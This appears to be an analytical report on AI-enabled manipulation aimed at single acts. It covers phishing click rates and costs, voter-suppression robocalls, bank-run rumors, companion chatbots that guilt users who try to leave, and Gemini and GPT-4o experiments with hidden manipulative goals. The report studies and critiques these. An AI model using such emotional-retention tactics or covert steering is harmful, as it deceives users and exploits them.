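| 5% | 10% | 500 | 40 | 9.4% |
| 10% | 20% | 2,000 | 10 | 2.3% |

Chatbots arguing about the 2024 presidential race each moved the vote by about 1.5 percentage points, which isn't enough in any of the three cases. In a race between less familiar candidates, a shift of 5% might be possible, which would be enough in the third case but not in the first two. On a ballot measure that few people had thought about, the shift might be enough in the second case as well.

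The last column depends on the turnout estimate, which already includes everyone who hung up, so the guess about how many people listen doesn't affect it. That estimate isn't statistically distinguishable from zero, and if recorded calls do nothing, any chatbot that converts someone is better. The same numbers would apply to a call that lowered turnout among the other side's supporters by an equal amount.

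A lie could make the comparison favor the robocall much more. If a false polling place kept one in twenty of the people called from voting, as the weak evidence from Canada might suggest, the call would be worth 3,000 votes. To match that, even with 2,000 conversations, the chatbot would have to convert three-quarters of the people it talked to.

The comparison also leaves out the effect of the opening text. In the 2018 trial described by Northeastern Global News, texts raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points, or 250 voters per 100,000, which is more than the recorded call added. A campaign could send that text without a chatbot, so only the effect of the conversations counts as AI uplift.

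On these assumptions, the short recorded call usually has a larger effect than the chatbot conversations, but hardly any of that effect is due to AI. A small campaign could hardly hold the conversations without AI. A threat model based on total harm would therefore rank the call first, while one based on AI uplift would give more weight to the chatbot, especially in obscure contests where more people reply.

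### An audience that chatbots already have

The low reply rates apply to campaigns that have to find people to talk to, whereas general-purpose chatbots already have an audience. The cybersecurity news site CyberScoop reports that these chatbots are becoming a primary way for voters to look up local races, candidates, issues and voting information. In the same report, Thania Sanchez of the States United Democracy Center notes that even an ordinary Google search now puts an AI summary at the top.

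That audience isn't automatically available for persuasion. In the covert experiment by Velez and colleagues, only a third of the targeted users had seen universal basic income mentioned after five weeks. The researchers then added economic news and conversation starters, and they estimate that reaching the final 60% would have taken 11 more weeks without them. In May 2025, however, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa unprompted, when people asked about baseball or sinus treatments. The episode quickly became a public example of the danger.

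Practical questions about voting are different because the user brings them up. Someone who asks where to vote is paying attention, wants a short answer and will probably act on it. A wrong answer, deliberate or not, could keep that person from voting without any argument. CyberScoop cites research and experts suggesting that AI systems have gotten better at basic facts but still aren't reliable enough to be anyone's main source. It recommends checking with a state or local election office.

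## Clicks, payments and staying online

Fraudsters and app companies also try to get people to do one small thing, such as click a link, send money or keep chatting. These acts are easier to measure than votes because a server records each one. They can also do more damage than signing a petition, since one click can give a thief access to a company's accounts.

### Is AI phishing more successful or just cheaper?

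Phishing emails are designed to trick people into clicking a link, often to a page with a password form. In spear phishing, the sender tailors the email to the recipient. Both are aimed almost entirely at getting the recipient to act, rather than at changing their beliefs.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test on 101 people recruited around universities, who thought they had signed up for targeted marketing emails. For one group, an AI tool looked up each person online, then wrote and sent them an email, and 54% clicked the link. The share was the same in a group that got an email written by human experts, and 56% in a group where a person could correct the AI's work. In a control group that got an email adapted from ordinary spam, 12% clicked.

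With about 25 people in each group, 54% is only 13 or 14 clicks, so the AI's true click rate could be more than 25 points higher or lower than the experts'. The comparison is also uneven because the experts wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a different one for each person.

The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same click rates. Microsoft, which sells email security, also gives 54% and 12% as the click rates for AI-automated and standard phishing. All three sets of results probably come from the same 101 people.

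Larger field experiments found lower click rates. For *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024) worked with a large university that already sent its staff fake phishing emails as training. GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote three emails from the same instructions, and each of 9,129 employees got one of the six. Of those who received GPT-4's emails, 12.2% clicked, compared with 10.9% for the professional's, a difference just short of statistical significance. The shares who went on to enter data were 5.4% and 4.8%.

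Who the email seemed to come from affected clicks much more than whether the AI or the professional wrote it. About 21% of people clicked when it seemed to come from their supervisor, compared with under 5% when it seemed to come from a colleague they didn't know who was offering them a job. The AI's email got clearly more clicks than the professional's on only one topic, glasses for a solar eclipse. Each wrote only one email on that topic, so the AI may just have written a better one that time.

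Neither author personalized the emails, the task on which AI should save the most work. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested personalized emails on about 7,700 people at another university. Software searched the web for each email address, and small language models running on a single graphics card wrote the messages. The personalized emails got clicks from 10.0% of recipients, a generic AI email from 3.7%, and a generic human-written one from 4.1%.

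Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalization almost tripled the click rate. The true increase is probably smaller, because the personalized emails went only to people with some public information online, while most of the generic emails seem to have gone to people without any, who clicked less often.

| Email | Little public information | Some | A lot | No usable information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
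| AI, personalized | 12.7% | 12.1% | 6.3% | not sent |
| AI, generic | 7.6% | 7.2% | 5.6% | 3.2% |
| Human, generic | 3.3% | 6.1% | 5.3% | 4.0% |

Across the first three columns, the generic AI email had an average click rate of 6.8% and the human one 4.9%. Compared with those rates, personalization raised clicks by a factor of about 1.5 to 2. Even this estimate is rough, because few people in those columns got a generic email.

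A skilled person did much better than the AI. A senior researcher spent seven minutes on each of 100 targets, and 24 of the 99 people who received the emails clicked. The AI models were far weaker than the best available in 2026, so the gap may since have narrowed or closed. But this experiment provides no evidence that AI beats an expert who has time to write to each person.

Each AI email cost about 3 cents, or 30 cents per click. At the average American wage that Heiding and colleagues use, $34.55 an hour, seven minutes of human work costs about $4, or $17 per click. At the Russian wage they also use, each click costs $2.64. The AI fooled fewer than half as many people per email but was between 9 and 55 times cheaper per click.

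If sending an email costs 1 cent, as Heiding and colleagues estimate, and one in twenty recipients clicks, a generic email costs 20 cents per click. A personalized AI email would cost 40 cents per click, including sending. Personalization therefore helps most when the number of possible targets is limited, as in an attack on one organization.

### How much a fraudster might earn

Heiding and colleagues also estimate that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. Their model gives the expected revenue from one email as

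chance of a click × chance that a click leads to money × amount gained

With their middle assumptions, this is 0.54 × 0.0235 × $136, or about $1.73, for both the AI and the experts. Hourly earnings differ because they assume that an expert needs 30 minutes per email, while someone supervising the AI needs one minute. Before subtracting the value of each person's time, the expert earns about $3.44 an hour and the supervisor about $100.

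But the experts in the experiment wrote one email for about 24 people. Divided among them, 30 minutes comes to 75 seconds per person, and at that rate the work would bring in about $83 an hour. Heiding and colleagues argue that a shared email wouldn't work as well on a larger and more varied group, which is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it. The chance that a click leads to money is also a guess, taken from ordinary online marketing.

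Crime figures can't show how much AI has added either. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded 1,008,597 complaints for 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion (IC3, 2026). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*, 22,364 of the complaints involved AI, with losses of nearly $893 million. That is about $40,000 per complaint, roughly twice the overall average. But victims often can't tell whether AI wrote a message, and the cases where they can may be unusual.

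Phishing complaints fell from around 300,000 in 2023 to 191,561 in 2025, even as AI tools became better and cheaper. People may have stopped reporting phishing, so the drop doesn't show that there is less of it. Microsoft (2025) reports that ransomware groups, which lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment, are moving away from phishing emails toward phone calls and fake technical support. Those methods need a live conversation, so AI might eventually save criminals more labor there than in email.

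### When users say goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and most earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what these chatbots do when a user tries to leave. Harvard Business School, where De Freitas works, paid for part of the research.

The researchers first had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each of six apps and say goodbye after four exchanges. On five of the apps, 37% of the replies to these goodbyes used emotional manipulation, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for wellness, never used it. The paper's summary gives 37% as the share for all 1,200 goodbyes, but that figure excludes Flourish, and the share across all six apps is 31%.

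To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion bot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The bot replied at random with either a polite farewell or a manipulative line taken from the real apps. In a separate experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further time (seconds) | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
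|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints at something left to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Refuses to let the user go | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that it is too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Claims to need the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

De Freitas and colleagues describe the largest effect as a 14-fold increase in engagement. That is roughly right for the number of messages sent, but the comparison group, who got a polite farewell, sent almost none. The most effective reply kept people for an extra 82 seconds.

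The hint kept people writing by making them curious, while the more forceful replies made some people angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment wasn't the reason they stayed. Among a sample of those who kept writing, 75% said again that they were leaving, many of them politely.

People may have sent some of the extra messages because a hint invites a reply, whereas the polite farewell closed the conversation. A friendly question about the user's evening might also have kept people chatting, but the experiment didn't test one.

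The resentment figures come from people who read one exchange and imagined using the app, so they don't show that anyone later quit. The hint kept people longest and caused no detectable backlash, while the replies people resented most, refusing to let the user go and claiming to need them, kept them for less time. This pattern is still worrying because a company that watched for complaints would learn to drop the crude tactics and keep the one that works best.

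Writing these lines didn't require a language model, because the researchers used the same fixed sentence for everyone in a group. AI provided the companion that people felt they had to say goodbye to, and that feeling didn't take long to establish. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15.

### Products that look better than they are

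Four economists have modeled when it pays a company to exploit what its customers fail to notice. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025), in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, call a product "glossy" if it looks better than it is. "AI" in their model means learning from data about users, not writing to them. The argument goes as follows:

1. A platform chooses which of several products to offer a user, who learns only slowly how good each one is.
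2. A glossy product gives the user misleadingly good impressions for a while.
3. By watching many similar users, the platform learns which products are good and which are merely glossy.
4. If the gloss wears off quickly, the platform can't profit from it for long, so it uses what it knows to offer good products, and users benefit.
5. If the gloss lasts, the platform earns more by offering glossy products of low quality, and users end up worse off.

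A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the length of time matters. Suppose a user keeps one product for a year and each month pays what it seems to be worth. The good product is worth $10 a month and looks it. The glossy one is worth $4 but looks worth $12 for the first *m* months. The platform earns $120 from the good product. From the glossy one it earns

12*m* + 4(12 − *m*) = 48 + 8*m*

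This is more than $120 only if *m* is greater than 9. If the gloss lasts six months, the platform does better with the good product. If it lasts eleven months, the platform offers the glossy one, and the user overpays by $88 over the year.

In Brookings' *A model of behavioral manipulation*, having more products to choose from makes the problem worse, because the platform can find more that look appealing but are bad. Users can protect themselves only by learning fast enough to discover and correct their mistake before the platform can exploit it for long.

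The model is theoretical and has no data on how long gloss lasts in practice. It is consistent with the companion experiments, where the most effective tactic was also the one people objected to least. It also describes a kind of AI uplift that has little to do with persuasive writing. A platform with click data from millions of people can learn what works without knowing why, and without changing anyone's opinions about anything but the product.

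### Many people doing the same thing at once

Some harmless acts become dangerous when thousands of people do them. In *How weaponizing disinformation can bring down a city's power grid*, Raman, AlShebli and colleagues (2019) considered fake notices offering cheap electricity during peak demand. They surveyed people about whether they would act on such a notice and pass it on, used the answers to model its spread, and simulated the effect on Greater London. In the simulation, enough people shifted their electricity use to cause blackouts across the city.

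The survey measured only what people said they would do, and everything after that came from models. The response rate matters a lot because a grid can absorb extra demand up to a limit. If it took 100,000 households to cause a blackout, a sender would need to reach 500,000 at a 20% response rate but ten million at 1%. Falling short of that number would do little harm, even if tens of thousands of people had been fooled.

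The study predates modern chatbots, and a language model would add little to a short discount notice or a text with the wrong polling date.

A bank run also depends on many people acting, but it can grow on its own because each withdrawal gives other customers a reason to worry. Even someone who thinks a rumor is false may withdraw their money if they expect others to believe it. Runs can happen quickly, as in 2023, when customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in 24 hours (Cyprus Mail, *AI generated content raises risks of more bank runs UK study shows*, 2025).

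The same article describes a study of AI-made rumors by Say No to Disinfo, a British research company, and Fenimore Harper, a communications firm. They polled 500 UK residents about AI-generated claims that their money wasn't safe. According to Tech Monitor, 33.6% said they were extremely likely to move their money and 27.2% said somewhat likely. The two companies projected from this that 1,000 ads would lead at least 405 people to withdraw their money, a total of about £3.3 million at the average balance of £8,267.

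That projection is hard to believe. It requires four people in ten to act on an online ad. When Chen and colleagues ran an ad offering $1 to talk with a chatbot, only 1.2% of the people who saw it started a conversation. Fear for one's savings is a stronger motive than a dollar, but if 1.2% of people moved their money, the total would be about £100,000. A communications firm could also gain business from banks that take the larger figure seriously. The poll numbers don't compare AI-made rumors with human-written ones, so they don't measure AI uplift.

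OECD's *AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns* (2025) classes the scenario as a hazard rather than an incident because no run took place. *Bank Run, Interrupted* is even further from real behavior because it used a language model to play the depositors. It checked some of the answers against human ones, then fed the results into a model of how panic spreads. This is a reasonable way to compare messages a bank might send to calm its customers, but it can't show how many real people would withdraw their money.

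### What one act can cost

The acts in these studies differ in how much harm they do, and those differences are much larger than AI's effect on how often the acts happen. The most effective companion reply to a goodbye took up 82 seconds of each user's time, or about 23,000 hours per million goodbyes. People who sign a petition give away an email address and get some unwanted mail. Business email compromise, in which fraudsters pose as a colleague or supplier to get a payment, cost victims $3 billion in 2025, according to IC3.

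At the university studied by Bethany and colleagues, one phishing attack that compromised seven accounts took more than 2,000 hours of staff time, at an estimated cost of $73,500, or $10,500 per account. Most attacks cost far less. The university put its total labor cost for phishing at $4.8 million over two years, or about $1,150 for each of its 4,192 incidents. Those figures leave out stolen data and lost work.

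A click is also only the first step, and 44% of the people who clicked in the experiment went on to enter data. A stolen password may still be useless, since Microsoft reports that requiring a second proof of identity blocks more than 99% of attacks that rely on stolen credentials. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind the study of personalized phishing, recommends that organizations assume some accounts will be compromised and limit what an intruder can do with them. This reduces the harm from each click, though it doesn't make people harder to fool.

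The harm per act also affects how much a higher success rate matters. Suppose an attacker needs only one person in an organization to click, and people decide independently. If each clicks with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* people does is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| People emailed | 5% click rate | 10% click rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 65% |
| 100 | 99.4% | more than 99.9% |

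Doubling the click rate helps an attacker considerably against a ten-person office but hardly at all against a large company, where someone would have clicked anyway. In a petition or an election, each additional person counts about the same, so doubling the success rate doubles the effect.

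## How developers and regulators test for manipulation

AI developers need to judge how manipulative a model is before releasing it, when there are no voting records or bank losses to examine. They can pay people to talk with the model and measure how it affects them, or count how often the model tries to manipulate them. The largest published test does both, and measures people's actions as well as their beliefs. Company policies and European law differ on whether beliefs or actions matter.

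### Nine studies in three countries

Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people. They ran nine studies, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

Participants first marked their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About two-thirds of them then discussed the subject with Gemini for at least five exchanges, while the rest read a set of flip cards on a screen. Afterwards everyone marked their view again and decided whether to take two actions.

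The policy studies used national issues, such as police use of live facial recognition. In the finance studies, people divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a riskier one. In the health studies, they chose between two invented supplements, such as a sleep tablet that worked fast but left some users groggy and a slower one with few side effects.

The flip cards made a one-sided case, just as Gemini did. In the policy studies, all six cards argued for the side the researchers had assigned. In the finance studies, three cards praised one fund and three criticized the other. The comparison therefore measures what a conversation with AI adds to a short written argument. This is closer to AI uplift than what the petition experiments measured, because they used a chat about something irrelevant as the comparison. It still isn't a full measure, because the studies included no human persuaders.

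The researchers gave Gemini a hidden goal, such as moving people toward the riskier fund, and one of two sets of instructions. In the "explicit steering" condition, they told it to use particular manipulative tactics. In the "non-explicit steering" condition, they did not tell it to manipulate, and they instructed it not to invent information or deceive anyone.

### Scoring beliefs and acts

The researchers measured belief in two ways, depending on where a person started. If the person initially disagreed with the side Gemini or the cards would argue, crossing the midpoint of the scale counted as a "flip." If the person already agreed or was exactly neutral, moving at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale counted as a "strengthened" belief, so someone who started at 60 had to reach 80.

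These cutoffs make the results easy to count but discard a lot of detail. A person who moves from 49 to 51 counts as a flip, while one who moves from 60 to 79 counts as unchanged.

There were also two measures of behavior. One was a commitment in principle and the other involved money.

| Subject | Commitment in principle | Commitment of money |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Sign a petition | Donate some of a bonus ($3 in the US) to a campaign group |
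| Finance | Ask to discuss the chosen investments with an adviser | Stake an extra bonus ($1 in the US) on them |
| Health | Ask to discuss the chosen supplement with an adviser | Give up some of the bonus for a trial supply |

The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, but participants learned this only at the end. Because they believed their choices were real, those choices are better evidence than answers to a hypothetical question. They are weaker evidence than the completed forms on live petitions that Hackenburg and colleagues counted.

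### Reading the odds ratios

Akbulut and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't, and an odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another. In the finance studies, 713 people in the explicit steering group staked their extra bonus and 431 kept it. In the flip-card group, 531 staked it and 489 kept it. The odds ratio is

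(713 ÷ 431) ÷ (531 ÷ 489) = 1.52

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the groups. The share of people who staked their money was 52% with the cards and 62% with Gemini. That is an increase of about a fifth, not the 52% that a ratio of 1.52 might suggest. When an outcome is common, an odds ratio makes the difference look larger than a comparison of percentages does.

The table converts the counts into percentages. The odds ratios in the last column compare explicit steering with the flip cards.

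| Subject and outcome | Flip cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) |
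| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) |
| Health: paid for supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |

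Gemini had its largest effects in finance, where it changed both what people believed and what they did with their money. But people staked their bonus on whatever mix of funds they had chosen, so some may have bet because talking it over made them more confident, whichever fund they preferred. In Britain and America, the bet would also make money on average unless a fall was more than twice as likely as growth, because the stake doubled if the investments grew, stayed the same if they stagnated and halved if they fell.

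In the policy studies, Gemini increased petition signing, while the increase in donations was not statistically significant. With non-explicit steering, the odds ratio was 1.25 for both, but far fewer people donated than signed, so the donation estimate is less precise. The results therefore don't show that signatures are easier to influence than donations.

In the health tests, Gemini with explicit steering flipped more beliefs than the cards did, but with non-explicit steering it strengthened fewer than they did. Neither kind of steering had a significant effect on what people did.

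People may be harder to manipulate about their health, but there are other explanations. The health cards contained reviews from supposed focus groups, and they changed beliefs more often than the cards in the other studies. Participants also found the health chatbot repetitive and rated its knowledge at about 3 out of 5, compared with more than 4 for the other chatbots. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's built-in safeguards on health may have made it less engaging.

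### Whether acts followed beliefs

On each subject, Gemini's largest effect on beliefs was greater than its largest effect on actions. In finance, explicit steering raised the share of strengthened beliefs by 32 percentage points and the share of people who staked their bonus by 10 points. Taken at face value, this suggests that AI adds more to a written argument when the aim is to change beliefs than when it is to trigger actions. The donation contest between Claude and professional canvassers suggested the opposite.

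However, the comparison favors beliefs because Gemini was told to change people's views or allocations, not to get a signature or a donation. The measures also cover different people, since only those who initially disagreed could flip their view, while everyone had the chance to act.

The petition measure also depends on belief. The researchers showed each person a petition that matched their final opinion, but counted a signature only if the petition supported the side Gemini or the cards had argued for. Changing someone's mind could therefore raise the count without making anyone more willing to sign petitions.

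By a rough calculation, changed opinions can account for about 4 of the 7 points by which explicit steering raised signing, and the remaining 3 could be chance. The calculation assumes that everyone who started out neutral or in agreement ended up on the assigned side, along with everyone whose belief flipped. On that assumption, about 840 of the 1,218 people in the flip-card group ended up on the assigned side, and 409 of them (49%) signed. In the explicit steering group, about 923 of 1,193 did, and 481 of them (52%) signed. If only 49% of those 923 people had signed, the overall signing rate would still have risen from 34% to 38%.

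This test is one of the few tests of AI manipulation that measure behavior, but it provides little evidence about acts that don't require a change of opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that their chatbots got signatures mainly from people who already supported the cause.

### Differences between countries

Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or America in 22 of 24 comparisons. They were more likely to make both kinds of commitment in policy and health, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. British and American participants differed from each other in 5 of 12 comparisons.

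Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results from one country may not apply in another. That seems a sensible precaution, but their comparisons between countries combine the people who talked to Gemini with those who read the cards. They show that Indian participants agreed to act more often across both groups, but not whether AI influenced them more. To find that out, someone would have to compare the difference between the Gemini and card groups in each country.

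### Trying to manipulate and succeeding

The studies also measured propensity, or how often Gemini tried to manipulate people. The researchers looked for eight tactics:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- turning people against another group
- casting doubt on other people and institutions
- making people doubt their own perceptions
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

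A second language model checked every response in the policy studies. It found at least one of these tactics in 30.3% of responses with explicit steering and in 8.8% with non-explicit steering.

Gemini was barely more persuasive when it used the tactics more than three times as often. Explicit steering flipped 49% of opposing beliefs and non-explicit steering flipped 46%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The shares of people who signed or donated were nearly identical. Across all three subjects, the two kinds of steering differed significantly on only three of the 12 outcomes, all of them beliefs, one in finance and two in health. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so it isn't clear whether heavier use of them explains those exceptions.

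A developer who tested only propensity would have judged the second version of Gemini much safer, although it was nearly as effective on policy. The hidden goal and a fluent argument seem to have produced most of the effect. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar finding from earlier experiments by Sabour and colleagues, in which a hidden objective alone was nearly as effective as explicit psychological strategies.

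Akbulut and colleagues argue for measuring propensity anyway, because manipulation is an attempt to get around people's judgment and so wrongs them even when it fails. They add that developers can reliably observe propensity before releasing a model.

The model that counted the tactics was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but it agreed with human raters on only 57% of difficult ones. On a small sample of difficult cases, its agreement with experts scored 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement between the experts and ordinary raters was slightly worse than chance. If people can't agree on what counts as an appeal to guilt, the figure of 30.3% depends heavily on which borderline cases the model counts.

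Gemini's responses contained a manipulative tactic more often when another language model played the participant instead of a real person. The share rose to 64.5% with explicit steering and 22.3% with non-explicit steering. This may be partly because the researchers could let Gemini behave more aggressively when no real person was taking part.

Some tactics may backfire. People were less likely to change their beliefs or act as Gemini urged when the conversation included appeals to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their beliefs when Gemini disparaged another group or cast doubt on outside sources. These are only correlations, and the researchers didn't correct for the number of correlations they tested. Gemini may also have appealed to guilt because people were already resisting.

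Google DeepMind cautions that behavior in these controlled studies doesn't necessarily predict real-world behavior (King, 2026, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*). The company says it plans to study audio, video and images, as well as AI agents, which can take actions themselves.

### A test that measures only beliefs

Shen and colleagues studied manipulation in everyday conversations where people ask a chatbot for advice. They recruited 1,035 people in the United States and Britain, who each picked a question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges. The model had a hidden goal that served a company at the user's expense, a hidden goal meant to benefit the user, or no hidden goal. The researchers also varied whether the model had personal information about the user.

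Shen and colleagues measured how much people's beliefs changed on a scale from 0 to 100. People who asked whether mental health apps work, for example, rated how far they agreed that paid tools are generally better than free ones. A company secretly using a chatbot to promote paid tools would care about sales, which the study didn't measure. Someone might come to think more highly of paid apps and never buy one, or buy one because the chatbot supplied a link at the right moment. The researchers call their work "behaviorally validated", but the behavior they measured was participants moving a slider to rate their beliefs.

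The PUPPET study is still useful for testing whether automated scores can replace measuring belief change directly. Shen and colleagues found that scores from four existing automated methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion didn't track how much people's beliefs had changed. Like the Gemini results, this suggests that counting suspicious tactics is a poor way to estimate influence. But the researchers used the size of each change regardless of its direction, so a person who moved away from the chatbot's position counted the same as one who moved equally far toward it. A detector could therefore spot successful manipulation well and still do badly on that measure.

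They also asked language models to predict the changes directly. The predictions correlated with the real changes at about 0.3 to 0.5, so they accounted for about 9% to 25% of the variation. Some models consistently guessed too high and others too low. Predictions this accurate might be good enough to choose which conversations a person should review, but not to replace human participants.

### Google's threshold

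Test results affect a model's release only if a developer has decided what result would be unacceptable. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. A model reaches the level for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings through conversations with people, and this would probably lead to severe additional harm.

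Google's threshold is about uplift, since it measures that additional harm against a world without generative AI. It also covers beliefs and behavior. Read literally, the "and" requires a model to change both, which would exclude a model that got people to act without changing their minds. Google probably didn't intend this, since its researchers count the two separately.

The restriction to conversations with the model matters more. It would exclude a campaign that used Gemini to write a million misleading texts, or a robocall in a cloned voice. Akbulut and colleagues also say that their studies don't assess AI as a tool for producing such material.

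Google calls the threshold exploratory, and its wording doesn't include a number for a "substantial" change. So an odds ratio of 3.44 in an invented investment task can't show whether a model has reached it.

The framework recommends only moderately strict protection against theft of a model that reaches this level. Google reasons that the harm would develop relatively slowly and that society could defend itself. This is plausible for opinions, which other people can dispute over months, but less convincing for a message that gives voters a false polling place, which can do all its damage in a day. However, nobody needs to steal an advanced model to send such a message.

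### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

OpenAI used to track persuasion as one of the main risks of its models. Two of its tests from that period, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay, measured actions. In MakeMePay, a model played a con artist who tried to get money from another model. In MakeMeSay, it tried to get the other model to say a secret word. These tests were easy to repeat, but because both participants were models, they couldn't show how often a person would pay.

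OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks. The framework covers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI said that persuasion risks didn't meet its criteria and that many of them needed solutions from society as a whole. It said it would address them through its rules for model behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

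The framework tracks a risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible to achieve at the same scale or cost without advanced AI, and either immediate or irreversible. Inducing a single act could meet the last requirement more easily than changing an opinion, because someone who misses a vote can't cast it after the polls close, while most changes of opinion fade. But a simple lie about an election would fail the requirement that the harm depend on advanced AI, since people can already send one cheaply. It would probably fail on severity too, because the damage from a distorted election is hard to measure in deaths or dollars.

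Manipulation returned as a subject in May 2026, in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with laws in California and the European Union. The framework lists harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Its definition begins with "the strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives influence operations, election interference and campaigns to manipulate public opinion as examples, so it covers beliefs as well as behavior.

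OpenAI sets out three levels of capability for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation, and it describes its approach to manipulation as "exploratory". It argues that monitoring models after release is often a better response to manipulation than testing them beforehand.

There is a good case for monitoring, because no laboratory test can show how many people an influence campaign will reach, and a company that watches its own service can notice someone producing thousands of political messages. But the company sees the requests and not their results, so a harmless-looking election reminder, like the one that lowered turnout in Florida, would not stand out. Monitoring also can't cover models that people run on their own computers.

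When OpenAI (2026) announced the new document, it said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing its most serious risks. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was revising that framework because a model called Astra had come close to a critical level of skill at cyberattacks. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the framework to classify the model. In November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, whose section headings cover containment, alignment, misuse and incident response. None of the headings mentions manipulation or persuasion, though the part on misuse could include influence operations.

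Anthropic also tested persuasion in a 2024 study that measured how much people's agreement with a claim changed after they read an argument written by a person or a model. Like PUPPET, the study measured beliefs rather than actions. Shen and colleagues cite it as showing that leading models were approaching human persuasiveness on new policy topics.

### European rules

Developers who sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to assess harmful manipulation as one of the large-scale risks of their most capable models. The code covers distortion of both behavior and beliefs, so it is broader than the opening words of OpenAI's definition.

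Article 5 of the AI Act is binding and focuses on behavior, so changing someone's opinion isn't enough to trigger it unless the change affects a decision. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It also bans systems that distort behavior by exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability. Both bans apply only if the distorted behavior causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

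Developers can't directly test whether a model could manipulate people into significant harm because, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, causing such harm in an experiment would be unethical. They used small sums and fictitious products instead. Their studies can show that a model changes what people do with a dollar, but someone still has to judge whether it could also change what people do with their savings.

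The requirement of significant harm is also hard to apply to small acts. A person tricked into signing a petition has lost very little, and even a voter tricked into staying home has lost only one vote. Article 5 counts harm to groups, though, so a scheme that kept thousands of people from voting might qualify. Akbulut and colleagues argue that harms too small to matter much to one person can be serious for a society, which is one reason they measured small acts.

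## Designing a test that counts actions

Developers decide what to test partly based on threat models, which describe who might misuse a system, how, and what harm would follow. Most research on AI persuasion measures opinions, so it fits threat models in which the harm comes from changed opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that researchers who care about what people do "urgently need to measure behavioural outcomes."

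### Should threat models focus on single acts?

Hackenburg and colleagues mainly argue that opinion measures miss mobilization. Someone who already supports nuclear disarmament may sign a petition after talking to a chatbot without any change on an opinion scale. They think people who agree but haven't yet acted are arguably the most important group for political influence. This argument holds even though they have only weak evidence that effects on opinions and actions are uncorrelated.

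Another reason to worry about single acts is that they can outlast changes in opinion. In the contests with debaters and canvassers, most of AI's effect on opinions had faded after about ten months, but a petition would still have had every signature collected on the first day.

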